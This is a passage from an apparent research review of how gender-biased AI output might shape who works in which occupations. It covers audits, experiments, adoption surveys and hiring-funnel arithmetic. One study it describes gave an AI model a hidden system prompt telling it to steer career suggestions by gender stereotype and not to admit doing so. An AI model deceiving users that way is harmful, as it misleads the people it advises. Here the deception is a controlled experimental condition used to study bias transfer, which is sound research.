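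Researchers running a trial can keep the model constant by pinning the version, which means using a dated copy that the developer does not change or running an open model on their own computers. The developer may still change the product around the model. Pinning also makes the trial less like ordinary use, because other employers will move on to newer versions.

Repeating an audit with the same prompts can show when models' treatment of gender has changed. Fulgu and Capraro gave three GPT models short phrases and asked who might have written them. The models attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to girls far more often than stereotypically feminine ones to boys. Bolzoni and Capraro later reused the phrases with GPT-5.5 and found no significant difference. Researchers can also repeat an audit to check for unannounced changes. After access to Claude Fable 5 was interrupted in June 2026,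 Bolzoni and Capraro compared 25 answers from before the interruption with 25 from after it on each of two questions, and found no significant change.

Each audit should include several wordings of the prompt. In Gupta and Brown's study, the wording made more difference in SD 3 Medium than in SD 1.5, so if an audit tests only one wording, an apparent change between versions could be due to that wording.

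To estimate exposure, researchers need to weight each version's audit results by how much people used it. The male shares in the four Stable Diffusion versions average 76.4% when weighted equally. If SDXL had produced 70% of the images people saw and the other versions 10% each, the average would be 79.1%. If SD 3 Medium had produced the 70% instead, the average would be 72.6%, more than six points lower with the same audit results.

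Statistical methods may help if nobody recorded the model versions. Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, propose a method that treats versions as hidden groups in the data and estimates how their effects differ. They demonstrate it in numerical experiments. For a labor-market study, recording the version would be safer than inferring it from the outcomes.

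### Using a model update as a test

A sudden model update complicates a study that lasts several years, but it can be useful in one that lasts a few weeks. When a developer changes a model that runs on its own servers, all users can receive the new version at about the same time. Unlike a ban or a new law, an update changes the model's output while people keep using the tool. The reason for the update usually has nothing to do with any one employer's hiring.

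Suppose women's share of shortlists rises from 38% to 43% in the month after an update. At similar employers using another company's model, it rises from 39% to 40%. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 4 points. If a repeated audit shows that the update raised women's share of the model's recommendations by 10 points, then each 1-point rise in the recommendations raised women's share of shortlists by about 0.4 points.

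The main difficulty is that an update rarely changes only one thing. The new model may also read resumes better or refuse more requests, and either change could alter a shortlist. Comparing occupations helps separate these explanations. Between SDXL and SD 3 Medium, images of teachers and social workers became much less male, those of programmers and construction workers remained almost all male, and those of pilots became more male. If such images affected applications, women's share of applicants should rise in teaching, barely change in programming and fall among pilots. A general improvement in image quality would probably not produce this pattern. Stable Diffusion is a poor test because users can choose when to switch, but the comparison would work for a hosted model that changed for all users at once.

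Google's suspension has a clear date and a cause unrelated to the labor market, but the change in exposure is uncertain because some users probably turned to other image generators. The feature's gradual return allows a second comparison, between subscribers and people who use the free app, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

A model update is most useful for studying outcomes that respond quickly, such as who appears on a shortlist or clicks on an advertisement. But women's share of all financial managers would barely change in the six months before Google began restoring its model's ability to generate images of people.

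## What experiments show about the effect of biased output on people

Biased output can change an occupation only if people who see it decide differently. Researchers can test this in experiments without waiting for the workforce to change, and they have found effects on beliefs, writing and hypothetical hiring choices. They can learn much less from these experiments about how large the effects would be at work or how long they would last.

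### Pictures and beliefs about who does a job

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) used occupations that few Americans know about, such as peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter). In one experiment, 130 people said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, looked at a mock page of Google image results, and answered again. Men made up 90% of the workers on some pages and 50% on others. After a balanced page, people named a woman 58% of the time, about 19 percentage points more than before. After a mostly male page, they named a woman 31% of the time, which was not a significant change.

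The 27-point gap between the two kinds of page therefore came mainly from the balanced one. Participants had assumed that these were men's jobs before they saw any pictures, so a page full of men gave them little reason to change their minds. In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly male pages did shift beliefs significantly toward men, but pages showing 70% women shifted them about three times as far toward women.

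In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) recruited a nationally representative US sample, of whom 423 people finished the task. Each participant looked up 22 occupations on either Google Images or Google News and rated the gender they associated with each, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before giving the same ratings. The average effect on these ratings was smaller for more familiar occupations.

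The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 more extreme than those of the text and control groups, which hardly differed from each other. If the scale is read as an occupation's gender split, 0.06 equals 3 percentage points. The gap was much larger for some occupations. The text group rated "model" (in fashion) −0.32 on average, and the image group rated it −0.62. The 0.06 measures stronger associations with either gender, so it is closer to a sharper division of jobs between women and men than to a general tilt toward men.

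According to *Representativeness and face-ism*, Kay (2015) found a similar result in an earlier experiment, where image search results could shift people's perception of the gender split in occupations by about 7%.

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment about financial managers, seeing AI-generated pictures made participants more likely to choose the white man. The combined share of choices going to white, Asian and Black women is closer to a measure of occupational composition. That share fell from 46.3% to 41.6% after participants saw the generated images and rose from 50.8% to 52.2% in the comparison group, which saw fractals, a difference-in-differences of about −6 points. Most of the fall was in choices of Asian women, from 20.2% to 17.1%, while choices of white women barely changed.

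These shifts followed exposures in which participants saw three generated images at a time for 1.5 seconds, roughly as long as people look at an image on a phone. But the experiment had only 100 participants across its two groups and tested one occupation, so 6 points is not a good estimate of the effect for nurses or carpenters.

Pictures can also affect beliefs about age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 459 people in which searching Google for images of occupations increased age-related gender bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. Age is a useful test because US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, so a stronger belief that working women are younger than working men is a mistake. A stronger association between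 nursing and women could be partly accurate.

### Hypothetical hiring choices

A belief about who usually does a job doesn't necessarily affect whom someone would hire, so Vlasceanu and Amodio showed the same 130 people pictures of one man and one woman and asked them to choose one for each job. Estimates calculated from the published test statistics suggest that participants chose the woman about 39% of the time after seeing a mostly male page and 64% of the time after a balanced one. In a later experiment with 128 people, the difference between mostly male pages and pages showing 70% women was about 33 percentage points.

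These effects are large, but nobody made a hiring choice without first seeing the pictures, so the experiment can't show how much of the 25-point difference came from the mostly male pages. Since the balanced pages changed beliefs more, they may also have changed the choices more.

Vlasceanu and Amodio estimate that the change in beliefs accounts for about two thirds of the effect of the pictures on hiring choices. This estimate is less certain than the effect, because they could randomly assign pictures but not beliefs. Participants had also just said who was more likely to do the job and who was more likely to get it, and some may have chosen a candidate to be consistent with those answers.

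The applicants had no resumes, and the participants had nothing to gain or lose. When people have so little else to go on, even a weak association can determine whom they choose. Recruiters usually know applicants' qualifications and experience and have to deal with the consequences of their choices, so claims about real hiring decisions need separate evidence. The same doubt applies to the hiring preferences in the 2025 experiment on age.

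### Career plans written with an AI assistant

Generative AI can also suggest an occupation directly. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for an imaginary student described in a biography. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some participants wrote without AI, and the others had to consult Llama 3.3, an open language model, at least three times.

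The researchers gave the model one of two system prompts. The neutral prompt told it to suggest careers based only on the student's experience and skills. The biased prompt steered it toward male-stereotyped careers for men and female-stereotyped careers for women, and told it not to acknowledge this.

A suggestion counted as stereotyped if people of the student's gender made up more than 60% of US workers in that occupation. The researchers also used a classifier to calculate an agency score, the share of sentences describing independence, achievement or the pursuit of goals.

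| Assistance | Essays | Stereotyped career | Agency score, essays about men | Agency score, essays about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 45.0% | 0.750 | 0.632 |
| Neutral AI | 41 | 39.0% | 0.676 | 0.644 |
| Biased AI | 42 | 71.4% | 0.723 | 0.481 |

The biased assistant raised the rate of stereotyped suggestions by 26 points compared with no AI and by 32 points compared with the neutral assistant. Both differences were statistically significant. The biased assistant also lowered the agency score in essays about women but had no significant effect on essays about men. Nobody in either AI group reported noticing anything unusual about the suggestions.

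Most of the model's bias carried over into the students' essays. When the researchers had the model write essays by itself, it suggested stereotyped careers in 74.0% of them with the biased prompt and 35.1% with the neutral one, a difference of 39 points. The difference between the students' essays was 32 points, about 83% as large. This rate of transfer is probably much higher than it would be for a picture seen in passing, because the students had to consult the assistant about the question they were answering.

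However, few students use an assistant instructed to stereotype. If two ordinary assistants differed by 5 points instead of 39, and 83% of the difference again carried over, the students' essays would differ by about 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need roughly 2,400 students in each group, compared with about 40 here.

The rate of stereotyped suggestions was lowest with the neutral assistant, which is evidence against the idea that any use of AI makes career advice more stereotyped. But it was only 6 points below the rate without AI, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.656). A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 27 points lower to 15 points higher, so the neutral assistant may have reduced stereotyping, made no difference or increased it somewhat.

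The neutral assistant's suggestions also showed a gender pattern. When writing alone, it suggested male-dominated careers for 67.5% of men and the same share of women. Such a career counts as stereotyped for a man but not for a woman, so a general tendency to suggest male-dominated work can keep the measured rate of stereotyping low. If many women followed this advice, male-dominated occupations would become more mixed, and female-dominated ones could lose women.

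### Why one experiment found little transfer

Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, found no significant difference in gender bias between students who wrote with AI suggestions and students who wrote without them. The 231 participants reviewed business plans in German. Three of the groups received suggested next sentences from versions of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The researchers scored the reviews by how often other words appeared near male and female words.

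The most likely explanation is that the suggestions contained no measurable gender bias to pass on. The researchers found a strong bias inside GPT-2, which placed career words much closer to men's names than to women's, but it did not appear in the sentences students saw. The researchers had further trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on student reviews, and the task, reviewing a business idea about ski instruction, gave students little reason to mention gender.

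The groups were also small, with 40 to 50 people in each online group, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from the published scores. The result is useful evidence that a biased model can produce harmless output for some tasks. It leaves open whether students would resist biased suggestions if they received them, which Hossain and colleagues later tested with a model they knew to be biased.

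Counter-stereotyped suggestions may influence people less than stereotyped ones. Hossain and colleagues also discuss a 2026 experiment by Baumler and Daumé, in which biased predictive text made people's stories more stereotyped, but suggestions that went against the stereotype did not cancel the writers' own tendencies. Vlasceanu and Amodio's balanced pictures, by contrast, changed beliefs considerably. Familiarity might explain the difference. A few pictures can supply much of what someone knows about an unfamiliar job such as peruker, but people have already heard years of stories about doctors and nurses, so a few suggested words may have less effect.

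### How long the effects last

Only one of these experiments included a later test. Guilbeault and colleagues gave participants an implicit association test immediately after the 2024 search task and again three days later. The test measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, male words and science words share a key. Sorting faster with that pairing than with the opposite one suggests that a person associates men with science and women with the liberal arts.

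Immediately after the search task, the image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The text group did not differ significantly from either group. Three days later, the image group was still the only one that scored significantly higher than the control group. This is some evidence of a lasting effect, but not that images have a more lasting effect than text, since the image and text groups did not differ significantly even on the first day (p = 0.09).

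Guilbeault and colleagues treat the implicit results as suggestive, partly because researchers disagree about the test's reliability. They did not repeat the explicit ratings, their main outcome, after three days, so the later test can't show whether someone still associated a particular occupation more strongly with women or men. Glickman and Sharot say it is an open question whether the bias persists, and Vlasceanu and Amodio measured beliefs and choices only in the original session.

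Persistence matters because people meet occupational images repeatedly. Suppose each exposure adds *e* points to a person's bias, and a fraction *d* of the accumulated effect fades before the next exposure. With regular exposure, the effect levels off at

e/d.

If each exposure to biased output adds 1 point to the effect and 20% of the accumulated effect fades before the next exposure, the effect levels off at 5 points. If 80% fades, it levels off at 1.25 points. An experiment that measures only the response to the first exposure would find a 1-point effect in both cases, even though the long-run effect is four times as large in the first case.

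People see images less regularly in daily life than in an experiment, and they might learn to ignore repeated images or notice that the images are inaccurate. Multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of images someone sees in a year would therefore overstate the total effect, even if each image had some influence.

### The content that AI output replaces

People in the control groups of these experiments have seen occupational stereotypes all their lives. Without AI, Hossain and colleagues' participants still suggested stereotyped careers in 45% of essays and used significantly more agentic language about men. Some had probably also used AI tools elsewhere. A control group therefore shows what people do without one further exposure, but can't show what they would do if they had never seen biased content.

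The effect of biased output can look small in an experiment when a stereotype is already strong, because the belief has less room to grow. An hour-long experiment also can't estimate the effect of growing up with AI-generated pictures and advice. Finding out whether they influence what young people study would require evidence from real choices over several years.

For the labor market, the relevant quantity is the effect of AI output compared with the content it replaces. Someone who asks a chatbot for career ideas might otherwise have asked a teacher, a friend or a search engine. If *b* is the bias in the content and *s* is the fraction of that bias that passes to the person, then

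net effect = s(AI) × b(AI) − s(old) × b(old).

Suppose a newspaper's stock photographs overstate men's share of engineers by 8 percentage points, and AI-generated pictures overstate it by 12. If readers absorb a tenth of the bias in either case, switching to generated pictures adds 0.4 points to their bias. An experiment that compared the generated pictures with fractals, which show no people, would find an effect of 1.2 points, three times as much. If the stock photographs had overstated men's share by 15 points, the switch would reduce readers' bias by 0.3 points, even though the generated pictures also overstate it.

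Existing images are already biased. Across 685 occupations that Guilbeault and colleagues could match to US labor statistics, Google Images showed 57.5% men on average, compared with 54% in the official figures. Google News text did not lean toward either gender on average. A generated picture that replaces a search image therefore replaces something already skewed, while one added to an article previously published without a picture may introduce a bias that the text did not have.

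People may also respond differently to the same content when they think AI produced it. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with arrays of faces, participants judged whether each array looked more sad or more happy, saw another answer and could then change their own. The researchers varied both the real source of the second answer and what they told participants about its source. The table gives the percentage of disagreements in which participants changed their answers.

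| Real source of the answer | Participants thought it was AI | Participants thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Another person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

Participants were roughly two or three times as likely to accept an answer if they believed it came from AI. This belief also strengthened the bias they learned from the AI's answers. By the last block of trials, participants who knew the answers came from AI judged 61% of arrays to be sad, while those who thought the answers came from a person judged 55% to be sad. Participants who knowingly saw other people's answers did not become significantly more biased. Replacing human advice with AI advice could therefore increase bias even if both were equally biased. However, people may trust AI less about careers than about a quick visual judgment.

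An experiment could measure the net effect by giving readers the same article with an AI-generated picture, the stock photograph its editor would otherwise have chosen, or no picture. The researchers would label the images as the publication normally does and ask readers about the occupation again several weeks later. For career advice, an experiment would compare an ordinary chatbot with the adviser, website or friend students would otherwise have consulted.

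## Finding out who uses AI, and for what

To apply experimental results to the workforce, researchers need to know how many employers, applicants and students encounter similar output outside experiments. Most published figures are too coarse for this because they record only whether a firm or worker uses AI. A bank that uses machine learning to detect card fraud counts as a user, as does one that uses a language model to rank job applicants, but fraud detection doesn't affect who gets hired.

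A study of the loop has to distinguish between different uses of AI, such as screening applicants, writing job advertisements, making illustrations and giving career advice. It also needs data on which model version people used and how often they followed its output. A biased ranking may have no effect if recruiters read every application regardless of rank.

### How the question changes the answer

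The main US source on business adoption of AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. From September 2023 the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". The table compares the results with figures from other US surveys.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
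|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| The same | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | about 18% |
| The same | July 2026 | 22% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who say AI does at least some of their work | September 2025 | 21% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
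| Workforce at firms whose executives report using language models | November 2025 | 54% |
| Workforce at firms whose executives report using any AI | November 2025 | 78% |

The unweighted figures for firms rose by 18 points, or almost sixfold, in under three years, but about 7 of those points came from the change of question. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports an immediate jump from 10% to 17% and attributes it to the new wording. The later rise to 22%, which Tran (2026) reports for the end of July in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, is growth in use, since the question did not change during that time.

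The old wording was especially poor for studying hiring. A furniture maker that used AI only to screen applicants could truthfully answer no, while a staffing agency doing the same could answer yes, because finding candidates is the service it sells.

The change also affected industries differently. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), measured adoption rose by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing and 10.6 in professional services, which were relative increases of 159% and 47%. A researcher who treated this growth as new exposure to AI would conclude that manufacturing had suddenly adopted it, and might then connect that with any change in women's share of factory jobs.

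Broader wording may still miss some use. European statistical offices show firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed used the European relationship between use in production and use for any purpose to predict that 34% of US firms used AI in early 2025. Half that share reported using AI when asked the new US question. One possible reason is that a concrete list reminds people of software they would not otherwise think of as AI, which could easily include the ranking feature in a recruitment system.

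Figures also depend on whether they count firms or people. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI. Such firms make up only 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of workers. Allen thinks the mix of large and small firms explains a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. However, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only to 32%, so most of the gap probably has other causes, such as how the question was worded or who answered it. The 78% comes from senior executives, who may know more about their firms' use of AI but, as Allen notes, may also feel pressure to report it. For studying occupational composition, the best weight would be the number of people each firm hires,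 but none of these figures use it.

Workers' answers vary too. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) got the 41% in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* by asking workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The 21% is from Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to reword an email could say yes to Bick and colleagues and still tell Pew that AI does none of their work. Occasional use is common. In Germany, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) found in *Low Barriers, High Stakes* that 64% of nearly 10,000 employees used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently.

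About 10% to 11% of firms in the Census survey answered "do not know" in late 2025 when asked whether they used AI, so the share of responding firms using it could have been anywhere from 18% to about 29%. Only about 10% of firms responded to the more detailed questions that the Bureau added that winter. Those roughly 117,000 businesses were enough to make random error small, but the results would still be biased if firms that use AI were more willing to respond.

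Others may know they use AI but not admit it. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use, and found a significant gap, which KQED puts at 30 points. Students may hide their own use, overestimate other people's, or both. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employees might instead overreport their use because their employers want them to use AI, and Imas agreed that context matters.

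### The cost of a wrong label

Any of these problems can put an employer in the wrong group. In the Census data, 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, but 23% reported that their workers used it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, and that some firms that have adopted it report no use by workers. A researcher who relied on either question alone would therefore mislabel some firms.

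Suppose a screening tool lowers women's share of hires from 44% to 40%, a true effect of 4 percentage points. A researcher uses survey answers to sort firms into users and non-users, but only 70% of the firms labeled users actually use the tool, and so do 20% of the firms labeled non-users.

| Label | Firms that really use the tool | Women's share of hires |
|---|---|---|
| User | 70% | 44 − 0.7 × 4 = 41.2% |
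| Non-user | 20% | 44 − 0.2 × 4 = 43.2% |

The observed difference is 2 points, half the true effect. In general,

observed difference = (p₁ − p₀) × true effect,

where p₁ and p₀ are the fractions of labeled users and labeled non-users that really use the tool.

The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the required sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a study would need about 2,400 hires in each group with correct labels and about 9,600 with these labels. Both figures are for independent hires. Hires at the same firm tend to resemble each other, so a real study would need more.

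If the researcher knew p₁ and p₀, dividing the 2 points by 0.5 would recover the true effect. But it would also double the margin of error, so the study would still need the larger sample. In practice the two fractions are uncertain. If p₁ could be anywhere from 60% to 80% and p₀ from 10% to 30%, an observed difference of 2 points could mean a true effect of anywhere from 2.9 to 6.7 points, before allowing for random error.

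Recording the wrong purpose increases the required sample size much more. If 20% of firms that report using AI screen applicants with it, and 5% of other firms do so without reporting it, the observed difference between the two groups would be only 15% of the true effect, and the study would need about 44 times the sample. National adoption figures are therefore of little use for estimating the effect of AI screening, even when they are accurate.

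The calculation assumes that the labeling errors are unrelated to hiring. If firms that hire few women are more likely to hide their use of AI, they lower women's share among the labeled non-users. The tool could then appear harmless or even helpful to women.

### What different records can show

Researchers have several alternatives to a general survey, each with different gaps.

| Source | What it can show | What it usually misses |
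|---|---|---|
| Surveys of firms and workers | National rates of use and broad purposes | Use in a particular hiring decision, the model version, whether people follow the output |
| Model providers' usage reports | Tasks for which people use the provider's models | The user's employer, rival models, decisions made after the chat |
| Vendors' records | Which employers turned on a feature, and when | Other tools the employer uses; outsiders rarely have access |
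| Mandatory audits of hiring tools | Employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion | Employers that ignore the law |
| Court disclosure | Facts that a vendor would not publish | Anything the court protects or the case does not require |
| Estimates of AI-written job advertisements | How much published text a model helped to write | Which individual advertisements it wrote |
| Surveys linked to administrative records | Reported use together with later jobs and pay | Any purpose that the survey left out |

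Even a detailed survey may not separate hiring from other uses of AI. The longer questionnaire in the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) lists human resources as one of 15 business functions. An employer could select it because a model ranks applicants or because a chatbot answers questions about vacation days. Writing a job advertisement would fall under writing or editing documents, along with letters and reports. The questionnaire has no question about model versions or how often managers accept a model's recommendation.

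A survey devoted to hiring can produce a much higher figure without being more precise. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a poll for Resume Genius in which 79% of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies used AI somewhere in recruitment. Most uses were administrative or early-stage tasks. A company could be counted for using AI to schedule interviews or to reject candidates, although only rejection directly affects who can be hired.

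Providers can observe what people ask their models, so they don't have to rely on users' memory or honesty. CXR's *HR Uses AI the Least but Recruits for It the Most* (2026) describes the usage data Anthropic publishes, with a dashboard that covers 974 occupations. But the subject of a chat doesn't identify the user's role. A request for interview questions could come from a recruiter, an applicant or a student. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a worker survey with measures based on chat logs and found that the log-based measures tend to place too many chats in activities common to many occupations. In hiring, they could classify a job advertisement simply as writing.

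The vendor of a recruitment system may know much more. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit, applicants allege that Workday's recommendation software disadvantaged people aged 40 and over. Workday argues that employers can decide whether to use its AI features (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so a list of its customers would not reliably show which employers screen with AI. In July 2025 a judge ordered the company to provide a list of customers that had enabled HiredScore AI features, according to HR Dive.

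That list would be close to what a researcher needs, but the judge later allowed Workday to give it to a third-party administrator, who would use it to check who could join the case. In May 2026, the court also refused the plaintiffs access to two other useful records. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data. So a lawsuit can establish that records exist without making them available for research.

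New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit of them every year and to notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A posted audit is good evidence that an employer uses such a tool, but a missing audit is only weak evidence that it doesn't. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

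The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A researcher would wrongly label these firms non-users. Illinois has also required employers to give notice of AI use since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Differences between states' laws may eventually help researchers isolate the effect of the tools.

### Estimating how many job advertisements AI wrote

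Job advertisements are public, so researchers can look for signs of AI in the text itself. They do this for a large body of text at once, because judging a single advertisement is much less reliable. In simplified form, the method compares how often certain words occur in human writing, in AI writing and in the text under study. If a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 1.4% of sentences in recent advertisements, the estimated AI share, α, is

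α = (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 10%.

The actual calculation combines many words. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that AI accounted for about 3% of the text in LinkedIn job postings from companies of all sizes. For small firms, the figure was just below 10%, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 304.3 million postings from January 2022 to September 2024.

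This is the opposite of the pattern in the Census data, where large firms are the most likely to use AI. Small firms may be more willing to have a chatbot write advertisements because they have no recruitment department, while large firms may edit the text so much that the method can't detect AI use. Either way, firm size is not a reliable substitute for data on a particular use of AI. A study that assumed large employers had the most AI-written advertisements could get the comparison backwards.

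These estimates are two years old, and text from newer models may be harder to distinguish from human writing. The estimates also can't identify which employers used AI, so they are better for comparing industries or months than individual firms. Indeed's Hiring Lab found that about 1 in 20 companies had a job advertisement that mentioned AI in late 2025. Such advertisements don't identify which employers used AI either, because a company seeking an AI engineer may have written its advertisement without AI.

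### Linking surveys to employment records

The most promising way to connect AI use with outcomes comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and again in 2024, covering 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They asked about chatbot use and whether employers encouraged it, which no official register records. They then linked the answers to administrative data on the workers and their employers, so they didn't have to rely on workers' memory for earnings and hours.

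*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* uses difference-in-differences and finds no effect on earnings or recorded hours, ruling out effects larger than 2% two years on. But its current summary also reports that adoption was associated with switching occupations. A null result for pay therefore doesn't show that occupational composition stayed the same, since people can change occupations without average earnings changing.

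The study covers people who use chatbots in their own work, not applicants whom a model screens. Researchers could study screening with the same design by surveying employers. For a sample of vacancies, they would ask whether software ranked the applicants, which product and version it was, and how often the recruiter departed from the ranking. They could then link the answers to records of the people hired, which would connect a specific use to the sex and age of new workers. The records would have to be recent, because those in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) end in December 2024 and can't show the effects of later models.

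### People who never use a model

Even a perfect record of who uses AI would leave out much of the exposure, because people also encounter its output indirectly. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may apply for a job through a system that uses one, read an advertisement that a model wrote, or see a generated picture of an engineer on a news site. A student may hear a chatbot's suggestions about suitable careers from a teacher. Surveys of users miss this kind of exposure because people often don't know how someone else produced what they read or see.

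The best available evidence on the extent of indirect exposure to AI concerns text. By late 2024, AI accounted for up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. Few of these documents would affect anyone's choice of occupation, but they show that people can encounter a good deal of AI-assisted writing without using AI. Roughly 40% of Europeans aged 16 to 24 report using generative AI for learning, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal, but this figure doesn't show how many of them ask it about careers.

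The number of documents is also a poor measure of how many people see them. Suppose AI writes 10 of 100 job advertisements. If those 10 come from well-known employers, they might get 4,000 of the 8,000 total views, or half.

Indirect exposure weakens comparisons between users and non-users even when everyone is correctly labelled as one or the other. Suppose students who ask a chatbot about careers meet ten biased suggestions a year, and classmates who never use one meet four through teachers, friends and advertisements. If every suggestion has the same effect, the difference between the groups is only 60% of the effect on users, and the comparison misses the effect on their classmates. A national advertising campaign with AI-generated pictures could reach both groups equally, and might change everyone's beliefs without producing any difference between the groups.

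Comparing whole schools or local labor markets can help if their total exposure to AI output differs. To measure that exposure, researchers could ask a sample of applicants and students to save the job advertisements, career advice and pictures of workers they see over a week. They could then ask the publishers how they made the pictures, and pool the text by town or occupation to estimate what share of it AI wrote. This would be slow, but it would record what people saw, including output from models they had never heard of.

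## From AI-assisted screening to who gets hired

A model can rank applicants in a biased way without changing who gets the jobs. Before a ranking affects a hire, someone has to see the advertisement and apply, a recruiter has to act on the ranking, and the applicant has to accept an offer. Recruiters call this sequence the hiring funnel because fewer people remain after each step. Audits such as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's end with the model's choice, so they can't show what happens to the bias in the rest of the funnel.

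### How a skew passes through the funnel

Take an invented occupation in which 100 women and 300 men apply for jobs. Employers shortlist 20% of each group, so women make up 20 of the 80 people on the shortlist, or 25%. A quarter of employers then adopt a screening tool that cuts the rate for women to 18% and leaves the rate for men at 20%. If women and men apply to both kinds of employer in the same proportions, the overall rate for women becomes

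0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 18% = 19.5%.

Women's share of the shortlist is now 19.5 / (19.5 + 60), or 24.5%, a fall of 0.47 percentage points. It falls by 1.9 points, to 23.1%, at the quarter of employers that use the tool and stays the same at the rest. If the later steps are neutral, women's share of hires also falls by 0.47 points. Their share of the whole workforce would change much more slowly, because most workers already have their jobs.

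The later steps may not be neutral. Their effects are easiest to follow in the ratio of women to men, because they multiply:

women hired / men hired = (women applying / men applying) × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ …

Each step's r is the rate at which women pass it divided by the rate at which men do. The tool's r is 0.9. If recruiters at the same employers then had an r of 1.11, they would cancel the tool's effect. If their r were also 0.9, the combined r would be 0.81, and women would make up 21.3% of those employers' hires.

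| Step | What can shrink a skew against women | What can enlarge it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Wording that attracts more women | A platform that shows the job mostly to men |
| Application | Women expect fairer treatment from software | Women expect worse treatment and don't apply |
| AI ranking | A low cutoff that most applicants pass | A high cutoff, where small differences in score matter more |
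| Human review | Recruiters search beyond the ranked list | Recruiters open only the top applications |
| Offer | Employers hire everyone above a fixed standard | Employers fill a fixed number of places, so men take those that women lose |
| Acceptance | Women accept more often than men | Women decline more often than men |

In the simple example, if the number of shortlist places were fixed and the employers with the tool gave men the places that women lost, women's overall share would fall by about 0.6 points instead of 0.47.

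### Who sees the job and applies

Advertising platforms can skew the applicant pool before any model ranks it. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2023 survey of the field, describes how researchers measure this on Facebook by running ads for several occupations, letting the platform optimize for clicks, and comparing the results by gender and race. An ad's wording can also affect who applies. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) randomly assigned gender-neutral language to ads on a Spanish-language technology job platform, and those ads attracted more female applicants. An employer that has a chatbot write its job ads could therefore gain or lose female applicants, depending on the wording.

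Applicants may also behave differently when told that AI will assess them. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job in the United States. They invited all 726 people who expressed interest to answer five interview questions in writing. They told some, chosen at random, that AI software would evaluate their answers, and told others that a hiring team would.

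| Announced evaluator | Women who completed the application | Men who completed it | Women's share of completed applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring team | 51.6% | 60.4% | 22% |
| AI software | about 69% | about 48% | 29% |

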